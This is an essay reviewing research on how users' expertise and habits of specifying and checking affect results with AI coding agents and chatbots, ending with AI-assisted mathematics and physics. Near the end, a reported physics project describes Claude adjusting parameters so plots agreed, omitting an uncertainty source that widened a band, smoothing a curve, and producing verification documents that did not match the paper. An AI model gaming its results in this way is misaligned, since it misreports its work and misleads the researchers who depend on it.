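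| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user worked in software. "Trouble" means clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code.

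Most of the improvement was between novices and intermediates. Experts did only slightly better than intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

The figures for troubled sessions are harder to interpret because experts ran into trouble less often, and Anthropic estimates that their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much, on average, as those of novices. If the experts' problems were also harder, the table may understate how much better experts are at recovering. On the other hand, novices who get stuck on routine tasks may be weaker than the typical novice, which would make the table overstate the difference.

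### Does the measure of expertise overlap with the measure of success?

Suppose two people ask Claude for the same script and get the same correct code, but one also asks Claude to write and run tests. The study would rate that person as more expert because of the request, and it could count their success as verified rather than ordinary because the transcript shows passing tests.

This overlap could in principle explain the whole gap in verified success. For example, if 90% of sessions succeeded in both groups, but novices left hard evidence for one in six successes and experts for one in three, verified success would be 15% for novices and 30% for experts.

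Novices also had a lower rate of at least partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. They failed outright in 23% of their sessions, compared with 8 or 9% for intermediates and above. But this difference explains little of the gap in verified success. If novices had at least partly succeeded as often as the others, and the same share of those sessions had counted as verified, their rate of verified success would have risen only from 15% to about 18%. The rest of the gap must come from more of the other users' sessions succeeding fully, or from more of their full successes leaving evidence, and only the first would mean better results.

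Even the rates of partial success have problems. Claude rated expertise from the whole transcript, including the ending, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more capable. Objecting to Claude's output can also count as a sign of both expertise and trouble. An expert who complains about a badly named column could be grouped with a novice whose program won't start, even though the expert's problem is much easier to fix.

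Neither the controls nor the accuracy checks remove this overlap. The controls concern only the task and the user's line of work. For the accuracy checks, Anthropic compared some labels with automatic records and found, for instance, that more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had changed some. The classifiers also agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean any share above half. But the reference model's input is the same transcript, with the same request for tests, so it could make the same mistake as the classifiers.

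A cleaner test would rate people's expertise from something outside the session, such as their work history, and check whether they were still using the code months later. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the code. Other research suggests that a session can go well without producing much code that lasts. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of 50 or more. But *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. The other 56% isn't a failure rate, because people also throw code away for good reasons, such as after trying out an idea.

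The overlap seriously weakens the claim that knowing a subject causes success. It matters less to someone deciding whether to specify and check, because that practice consists of giving precise directions and asking for verification. Read this way, the study found that sessions with more specifying and checking ended better, even by the looser measure. It can't show whether the practice improved the results or whether people who know their subject tend to work this way and would have succeeded anyway.

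### Does it help to be a programmer?

Anthropic also compared occupations, which Claude inferred in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary. This avoids most of the overlap, because occupation isn't a rating of how someone writes requests.

In sessions that changed code, people in software-related occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. They achieved at least partial success 89% of the time and everyone else 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software workers on verified success. Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, and the five-point gap stayed the same.

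Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are used to delegating and so are good at directing an agent. But they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code. The figures are consistent with that, but people choose their own tasks, and Claude judged each session against the user's own goal. A lawyer who wants a script to find contracts with a missing clause has probably set an easier programming problem than an engineer who is changing a payment system. Claude may also have misidentified some users' occupations. An engineer who builds software for a law firm works with legal files and vocabulary, so Claude could mistake the engineer for a lawyer, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

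### How professional developers keep control

The evidence about what experts do differently is weaker. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 146 sources directly about vibe coding. Only 58 were empirical studies or tool evaluations, and 45 were people's accounts of their own experience.

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 professional developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, and surveyed another 99. All of them had at least three years of professional experience. The study ran from August to October 2025.

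Eleven of the 13 were working on new features, and the other two were only debugging. All eleven kept control of the plan. Eight wrote their own plans, two corrected a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written.

The developers then gave the agent a little of the work at a time. Huang and colleagues found that the median developer had the agent carry out an average of 1.8 separate instructions per prompt. One developer wanted users to be able to score an annotation from 1 to 4 by hovering over it and pressing a number key. In the prompt, the developer explained how the feature should behave and which part of the screen to ignore for now, then listed three steps: adding the score to the data, making the keys work, and displaying the scores. The developer told the agent to do only the first step. Two other developers had plans of 70 and 71 steps, but neither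 had the agent carry out more than six at once.

Nine developers, all working within their expertise according to Huang and colleagues, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, who were working on something unfamiliar, gave the agent more freedom and didn't necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions and the running program instead, and two of them refused to let it install certain packages. A fourth, also working on something unfamiliar, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

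All were experienced programmers, so general skill can't easily explain why some reviewed the code and others didn't. Familiarity with the particular task is a more likely reason, which fits Anthropic's decision to rate expertise task by task. But only four developers were unfamiliar with their task, too few to be confident about this.

The survey respondents preferred to give agents well-defined work. Twenty-eight described agents as suitable for following a clear plan, and two described them as unsuitable. Seven said agents were unsuitable for vague or open-ended tasks, and nobody said they were suitable. Twenty-three said they couldn't rely on agents to produce code that needed no checking or changes, and five said they could.

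This study included no novices, so it can't show that planning and small steps distinguish experts from anyone else. It also didn't measure whether these habits led to better software. The respondents' opinions about what works are weak evidence that they did, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Planning first may also be less common than these sessions suggest. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites a study of 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat* is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and meticulously corrects what the agent produces. Even among vibe coding sessions, such users account for 36.7%.

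Experts may therefore supply much of their specification as corrections. They can do this without foreseeing every detail, but they must recognize a wrong one when they see it, which novices often can't do. The drawback is that models can keep relying on an early wrong guess, as Laban and colleagues found when they gave models instructions piece by piece.

### Similar worries, different responses to errors

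In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and 54 professionals.

Professionals, novices and people without a programming background had similar opinions of the code they got. They tended to agree that it was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look correct but behave incorrectly. They differed more in how often they checked it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it. A similar share of novices said they often checked it, and only the group without a programming background included people who said they never did.

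Fawzy and colleagues interpret this as a gap between perception and action: nearly everyone knows about the risks, but people with less experience are less able to act on them. But in their detailed results, only two of the seven statements about checking and debugging drew clearly different answers. People without a programming background were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging an error themselves, and to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

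The groups didn't differ reliably on the other five statements, which included running code without checking it first, testing it carefully, and trusting code they didn't fully understand. The groups also gave similar answers about planning a task before prompting and defining tests in advance. The median answer to both was "agree" in all three groups.

Both clear differences are in what people do after something goes wrong. Someone who can't read code can do little except ask again, so these answers suggest a lack of skill more than a lack of care. They also fit Anthropic's finding that novices abandoned troubled sessions about three times as often as other users.

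The differences between groups in this survey seem mostly to reflect practice. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without AI, a person's group no longer predicted any of the differences in checking or debugging. People who did more coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often. The groups are still meaningful, because hours of coding are a large part of what makes someone a professional. The survey was also too small to rule out a remaining difference. After these adjustments, professionals' odds of checking more often were an estimated 1.4 times those of people without a programming background, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.34.

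Different stakes may explain part of the difference in checking. More than two-thirds of professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of people without a programming background, who mostly used it for hobbies and personal projects. It can be sensible to skip the checks on a birthday quiz for a friend, but not on a client's invoices.

All of this is self-reported. Two people who say they plan before prompting may mean quite different activities, and a survey can't show that.

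### Teachers and developers at work

In *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding*, Lin and Zou (2026) compared 28 teachers with no programming background, 15 of them still in training, with 10 expert developers who regularly used AI coding tools. Everyone had 30 minutes to build an educational app while thinking aloud. The teachers chose what to build, while the developers worked from requirements that teachers had written.

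The developers began by making those requirements more precise. They looked for ambiguities, considered what was feasible and set criteria for success. One found that developers understood the problem better when the AI asked them clarifying questions. They divided the app into parts that they could test separately, and had the AI write tests for what users would commonly do. Like the teachers, they didn't read the code line by line. One complained that AI-generated code always looks clean, so reviewers can no longer use sloppy passages to decide where to look.

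The teachers tested their apps almost entirely by hand. One checked that the first question of a quiz led to the next, but didn't try all the wrong answers. If the quiz had marked an untried wrong answer as correct, this check would have missed it.

But the teachers were demanding about whether an app would suit their pupils. One rejected red feedback because children would feel they had made an error. Another turned a classroom activity into an after-school one because young children would lose patience if the app responded slowly.

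The developers were better at verification and the teachers at validation. A developer whose requirements include "show feedback after each answer" can test that feedback appears every time without suspecting that the color is a problem. The teacher notices the color at once but may miss a question that gives no feedback.

This complicates Anthropic's conclusion that command of a subject is what matters. The teachers knew their subject but still didn't try the wrong answers when testing their quizzes. The accountant in Anthropic's example knew the rules, but also stated them exactly and looked for a case where the script broke them. A study based on transcripts could easily miss this difference, because a session could count as a verified success if a teacher tried one question and told Claude that the quiz worked.

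Success rates also don't show what people decided not to attempt, since a session that meets a smaller goal looks just as successful as one that meets a larger goal. Two teachers doubted that vibe coding could deliver their original ideas and built something smaller. One had imagined an AI tutor for every student but built a course with several modules. The other had planned to translate a textbook but built a course-selection page in several languages.

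The comparison isn't entirely even, because the developers started from written requirements and used tools they already knew, while the teachers had to come up with an idea and use a platform chosen for them. Lin and Zou also describe how people worked but did not measure whose apps had fewer faults.

### Do experts give an agent small steps or large ones?

Huang and colleagues found that professionals typically gave an agent about two instructions at a time. In Anthropic's data, a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. It may seem that experts kept close control of the agent in the first study but let it work more independently in the second.

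However, the first study counted steps, meaning instructions from the person, while the second counted actions Claude took, such as reading a file or running a command. A developer might give the single instruction "Make the login page reject expired passwords, and run the tests." Claude could then search for the login code, read three files, edit two of them, run the tests, fix a mistake and run the tests again. The first study would count this as one or two steps, and the second as nine actions.

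Huang and colleagues studied no novices, so we can't tell whether 1.8 steps is more or fewer than a beginner would give. Anthropic did compare experts with novices, but much of the difference came from the kind of work they did. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each level of expertise went with 9% more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more, compared with 140% more before adjustment. Part of the remaining difference may come from how Claude rated expertise, since a user who asks for verification causes Claude to run more commands.

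More actions per prompt aren't necessarily a sign of skill. Claude took the most, about 16, when it made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, and about eight when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A long chain of actions can therefore follow a precise instruction from someone who knows what they want, or a vague one from someone who has left the planning to Claude. The professionals who reviewed every change were probably more like the users who kept control of the details.

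Newer models may explain some of the apparent conflict. The 13 developers most often used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's data run until six months after those observations ended. One survey respondent had already noticed in 2025 that they no longer needed to break up tasks that had required it a few months earlier, so the same professionals might give an agent larger steps today. But better models can't explain the gap between experts and novices in Anthropic's data, because the adjusted figure controls for the month and the model family.

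In the average Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. In the other study, the developers with 70-step plans divided the work in much the same way. They decided on the whole job in advance and then handed it over in pieces.

Neither study tested whether small or large steps give the same person better results. A sensible limit on the size of a step is the amount of work the person can check before giving the next instruction. The developer who was adding scores to annotations could inspect a change to the data in about a minute. If the agent had done all three steps and no scores had appeared, the fault could have been in the data, the keys or the display. With tests that cover the whole job, a person can hand over much more at once, as Sumner did with Bun.

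## Can novices acquire what makes experts succeed?

Expertise can mean knowing the subject, knowing a technique such as programming, or having a lot of practice with AI, and people can have one of these without the others. In an essay for Boston University, a biostatistician with a medical degree describes using AI to build software that finds published studies and extracts their statistics. The results looked good at first, but when the statistician checked them more closely, some statistics were wrong and some results were missing. The model had also invented a method instead of applying an established one, without disclosing this. The statistician knew the subject well enough to catch these errors but couldn't review the software engineering. The statistician's colleagues had little background in Python development either, so they only spot-checked the output.

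Whether novices can catch up depends on which of the three they lack and whether it causes better results. Researchers can test causation most easily for practice, because they can randomly assign people to a workshop but not to a medical degree.

### Knowing the subject

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to identify the condition in medical scenarios. The models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

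When researchers test a model alone, they give it the whole scenario. A person using the model has to decide which facts to type in and then pick out what matters in the reply, and can lose information at either step.

People may leave out symptoms or play them down. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test medical chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots recognized emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children. When the user then played down the symptoms without adding any medical facts, the chatbots treated the case as less urgent and took no further action.

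A reply can also contain the right information and still not help. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a dizzy user receives relevant medical information, but the only thing they need to do for now is answer a question that appears at the very end of the reply. If they have weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care. If they skipped a meal and soon felt better, brief self-care advice might be enough.

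A doctor would probably mention the weakness without being asked. So subject knowledge may improve results by helping people decide what to put in a request and what to look for in the answer. But Bean and colleagues didn't compare the public with doctors using the same models, so their study can't show how much of the gap medical knowledge would close.

Conversation doesn't always make results worse, either. In one test, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that more natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and that forcing a model to choose between A, B, C and D caused some of the failures. A real patient can also answer follow-up questions, unlike a written case.

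A novice may be able to pick up the medical knowledge a request needs without learning all of medicine. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students spend three days learning how language models work, some with ChatGPT and some without. Beginners who used ChatGPT with no other help averaged 38% on the final exam. Those who also received a list of essential topics, in a recommended order, averaged 45%. Those who instead had to study for an extra hour a day averaged 37%. The seven-point gain from the list could be due to chance, but using a list takes much less effort than three more hours of study. The equivalent for a patient would be a list of warning signs to report.

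Students who already knew more about the topic didn't gain more from ChatGPT than the others. This doesn't contradict the medical results, because the students had days to ask follow-up questions, and the exam tested what they had learned rather than whether they could get a correct answer from the model.

### Practice with AI

Skill in writing prompts and in filtering and checking the answers did predict larger gains in Anand and Idan's experiment. However, they list this skill among the students' self-assessments in one place and say in another that they inferred it from behavior, so it is unclear how they measured it. More students also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20) than out of the group with it (nine).

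Anthropic (2026) has far more data on practice. Its Economic Index report uses conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The long-standing users succeeded about five percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap was about three points within the same narrow kind of task, and about four after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use. Long-standing users were also more likely to work through several versions with Claude and less likely to hand over a whole task.

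They may have learned from experience, but the gap could also come from who keeps using Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 65%. If 40 of the less successful half and 10 of the others give up within six months, the average among those who remain is 68%, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that early adopters may also be more technical than people who joined later. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

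Experiments that teach the skill directly are more convincing. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 novices to two kinds of training. One group watched a video tutorial on prompting and practiced with ChatGPT. The other practiced only stating requirements, for a Tetris game and an email proofreader, while software pointed out what was missing or wrong. For instance, if someone wrote "Use keys to move pieces", the software could show a game in which pieces moved upward, which the requirement didn't rule out.

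Before and after the 40-minute training, participants wrote prompts to reproduce other games and chatbots from examples of how they worked. The group that practiced requirements raised its average score from 22% to 41%, while the other group gained less than one point. Half of the score was for the requirements themselves, which the training taught directly. The other half was for what the model produced from the prompts, where the gain was 12.7 points.

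The trained group improved mainly by leaving out fewer requirements, down from 5.6 to 3.2 per person. Incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Prompts with more missing requirements led to clearly worse results, whereas the number of incorrect requirements had almost no connection with quality.

The experiment was small, and Ma and colleagues tested people immediately after the training. Participants also described an existing program, so they had to notice and state requirements but not decide what they wanted.

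*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can learn to judge prompts and answers. At a French school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, they and 40 other pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

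Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final scores were modestly higher. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of individual pupils, and the analysis left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources.

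More general advice about working with AI has weaker support. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some pairs had to discuss a plan aloud and have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript. They produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked as they liked, partly because many couldn't connect with each other. Training people to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" was associated with higher quality, but only among the best documents. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain part of either result.

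Teaching people where models tend to make mistakes might also help. An earlier experiment found no benefit from one method of doing this, but *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) revisits the method and finds a benefit using a different measure of success.

### Learning a technique while AI does the work

A novice who has AI write code gets less of the practice through which experts learned to program. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured the effect on 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two small tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

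The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people need to check a model's code. Shen and Tamkin think those without AI learned more because they ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them. AI didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

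The scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
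| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the library did about as well as those without AI, or better. Typing out the assistant's code by hand took longer than pasting it and didn't notably change scores, so the effort has to go into understanding. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

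Trials in schools and universities also suggest that the way people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised performance on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews another, in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. On a later test without AI, students who had used AI with a structured way of prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while students who had used AI without that structure scored 0.09 higher.

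These experiments show that people can learn a technique with AI or fail to, but they don't show that having the technique leads to better results with AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. A novice may not need the technique for a small task with an obvious result. The technique matters more when a program runs and produces plausible output despite a fault in its code, which the statistician had no good way to rule out.

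### Why novices gained most in customer support

In some jobs, novices gain more from AI than experts do. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer support workers who received an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14% on average. Novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while experienced and highly skilled workers barely changed. In a later version covering 5,172 workers, the average gain was 15%, and the most skilled workers became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

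The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best workers, so novices could benefit from expertise they didn't have, while the experts already worked that way.

Novices also had little to specify in this work. In routine customer support, the customer brings the problem, similar problems recur, and customers often say so if the problem isn't fixed. Someone asking a chatbot about dizziness has to supply the important facts and may not find out that the advice was wrong until much later.

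Shen and Tamkin cite a study of less routine work, in which small-business owners in Kenya received advice from GPT-4. The advice improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for those who weren't. Owners had to decide what to ask about and which advice to follow, and nobody had built the habits of successful owners into GPT-4.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer support study mainly measured what people achieved with AI, whereas the quiz in Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment measured what they could do without it. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) looked at both. AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI.

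People can still learn while using a tool at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that the assistant helped customer support workers learn, perhaps because the workers could see how customers responded to each suggestion.

### What can tools supply?

Tools could pass on some habits of people who specify and check, much as the support assistant passed on those of good support workers. For example, a tool can ask the user for missing facts, as the health assistant described in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) is designed to do. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred this assistant to the model it was based on and found it more helpful, though these ratings don't show that its advice was more accurate.

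A stated assumption can help someone who wouldn't have known what to mention. A patient may not realize that weakness on one side matters, but can easily correct a chatbot that writes, "I'm assuming you have no weakness on one side." Tests can also help people who can't read code. The teachers who didn't try every wrong answer in their quizzes could have had a tool try them all and list how the quiz marked each one.

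A subject expert can also build a safeguard into a tool once for everyone who uses it. In a Kenyan deployment described in *SIM-UT*, the chatbot at first maintained its warning in only two of nine scenarios where the user played down the symptoms. After the developers made changes, versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma did so in all nine. Adding rules to the prompt wasn't enough, so the developers also had to change the software around the model.

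Whether experts keep their lead as models improve probably depends on where that lead comes from. A model that makes fewer programming mistakes leaves fewer for a programmer to catch, though software workers' small lead in Anthropic's study of Claude Code didn't shrink over seven months. But in Bean and colleagues' study, the models already did very well when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge might not help much when a user leaves out the important symptom.

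So far, there is little sign that better models make stating requirements less useful. When Ma and colleagues gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a newer model than GPT-4o, the gain from requirements training rose from 19 to 23 points, because o3-mini followed the stated requirements more closely. The gain from ordinary prompt training rose only from 1 to 2 points.

Ma and colleagues also tried a tool that automatically improves prompts. It added some common requirements, such as a message when a game ends in a tie, but in 51 cases it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning squares.

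## When does an open question serve better than a specification?

The advice to state requirements first works only if somebody knows what to require. Ma and colleagues' participants knew, because they were describing games and chatbots they could see. People who are starting something new often have only a problem, and they find out what they want by looking at attempts to solve it.

Suppose a gardening club keeps its tools in a shared shed and decides it needs a website for booking them. The secretary could specify the rules: each tool has a calendar, two members can't book the same tool for the same hours, and nobody can hold more than two tools at once. Instead, the secretary asks a coding agent for three rough versions of "a page that helps members share the tools" and shows them to the members. They ignore the two with calendars and like the third, because a line at the top shows who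 has the key to the shed. The club has plenty of tools, but members keep walking over and finding the door locked.

The careful specification would have given the club a working, fully tested solution to the wrong problem. Programmers have long built prototypes to avoid this mistake, but a prototype used to take days or weeks. An agent can now build three in an afternoon, which may be less time than the secretary would have needed to specify one.

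Sometimes an open request is enough. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 for "the most impressive thing I can share with people", requiring only that it fit inside a blog post and have a visceral effect on readers. On the first attempt, the model made a video with a twist ending, which Mollick thought was about as good as a human expert's work. He couldn't have specified the twist without thinking of it himself. He could also judge the video by watching it, and a dull one would have wasted only a few minutes. This was one result judged by one person, so it doesn't show how often such requests succeed.

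### Are models still worse at exact tasks than at vague ones?

The computer scientist Daniel Jackson argues in *LLMs are not calculators* (2025) that language models are very good at expansive tasks, even with vague directions, and poor at "sharp-edged tasks that call for exact reasoning". Older software, by contrast, could search a design exhaustively for subtle bugs but couldn't suggest features for an app.

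Jackson tested this by asking whether adding someone's number to a phone book and then removing it always restores the phone book's previous state. It doesn't if the number was already there, because adding it again changes nothing and removing it deletes the original entry. Jackson says that Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples, would find this case immediately. GPT-5.1 missed it in one run. In another, it found the case, but only after listing conditions that it wrongly presented as enough to guarantee the property. It also raised possibilities Jackson hadn't mentioned, such as the request to remove a number reaching the server before the request to add it.

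Jackson thinks a model does better with a problem's original words than with the abstract form programmers learn to use, in which "friends" on a social network become connected points in a graph. Given the original words, the model can assume that friendship is mutual and that people may see their own posts. But it may make these assumptions even when the specification contradicts them, such as when it describes a site where fans follow celebrities who don't follow them back.

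Jackson wrote in December 2025, and the claim about exact reasoning is now much too strong. GPT-6 Astra has since met more than 2,000 formal obligations for Djinnlang's translator, and models have settled famous conjectures. But a verifier checked the Djinnlang work, whereas Jackson looked at unchecked answers. A model's first answer to an exact question may plausibly still contain a subtle error, though two runs of an older model on one question are weak evidence of how often that happens.

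### When the idea comes from the model

Several results from 2026 don't fit the comparison of language models to compilers. A compiler finds an efficient way to express the method in the programmer's source code and adds no new ideas.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on an ordinary square grid give about 2*n* such pairs, and a cleverly scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

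The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches a tiny region around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so two different inputs can't give the same output. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out the map that refuted it, which someone found using the AI model Fable. It takes *x*, *y* and *z* and returns three numbers:

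- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with fraction arithmetic. For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a map this size could have up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel, while each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. The conjecture is still open for maps of two numbers.

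Both questions were exact and both answers could be checked, but neither question contained a method or indicated whether the conjecture was true. The person's part still fits the comparison with a compiler, since it is to define what counts as an answer and make sure that something checks it, but the model had to invent the argument, which a compiler doesn't do.

Checking matters more when people can't rely on recognizing a familiar method. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read that, but mathematicians could run the Lean version and see that it compiled. Anthropic later used Claude to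 shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

A check can confirm that a result is true without showing why. Tao writes that the Jacobian counterexample looks like a "massive miracle" when presented as formulas. Others later worked out a geometric explanation, and he wrote his own version to understand it better. Someone who wants that kind of understanding has to keep asking questions after the answer passes the check.

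An open question can also come first and produce a precise claim to check. Anthropic (2026) describes physicists studying gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They calculated amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is, for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then spent about 12 hours deriving and proving the formula. The formula also agreed with two relations that physicists already knew. Nobody could have put the formula in a specification, because the physicists hadn't found it yet.

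### Physics that took an expert to check

Much research has no equivalent of Lean. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 producing a theoretical physics paper with Claude Opus 4.5. He explains in *Vibe Physics* that he allowed himself to give instructions only in words and never edited a file.

The paper is about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The goal was to correct the prediction at the Sudakov shoulder, a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations give nonsensical results. Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and check every step.

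He first asked for the whole paper in one prompt, and every leading model failed. The prompt was detailed about what the paper had to contain: a derivation of the central formula, a comparison with earlier results, numerical checks against an existing program, and a plot with uncertainty bands. But it didn't specify what would make each part correct.

He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini draw up a plan, which came to 102 tasks in seven stages, and Claude worked through it. Three days in, there was a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found serious problems:

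- Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree.
- He had specified which sources of uncertainty a plot should include. Claude left one out because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother.
- The central formula was wrong. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later calculation depended on it.
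- When he asked for proof that the formulas agreed with simpler known results, Claude produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

The wrong formula looked natural enough that even Schwartz didn't notice the problem at first, and he took hours to confirm it. He then explained it to Claude in two sentences, and Claude derived the correct version. Having the other models check Claude's calculations helped, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms.

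Standard tests in the field, such as checking whether the new result reduces to an older one in a simple limit, revealed many of the remaining errors. These tests work like the property tests for the restaurant's bill-splitting program. Claude couldn't identify which tests to apply, but once Schwartz named one, Claude could carry it out in about five minutes. He thinks an inexperienced student might need two weeks.

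Schwartz estimates that the finished paper, which contains a new theorem, would have taken him three to five months without AI. By that estimate, working with Claude was roughly six to eleven times as fast, even with all the checking. Duraisamy (2026), in *The final few feet*, argues that people have paid too little attention to this way of interacting with a model. It requires an expert, though, because someone without Schwartz's knowledge would have had the same professional-looking draft after three days and no reason to doubt it.

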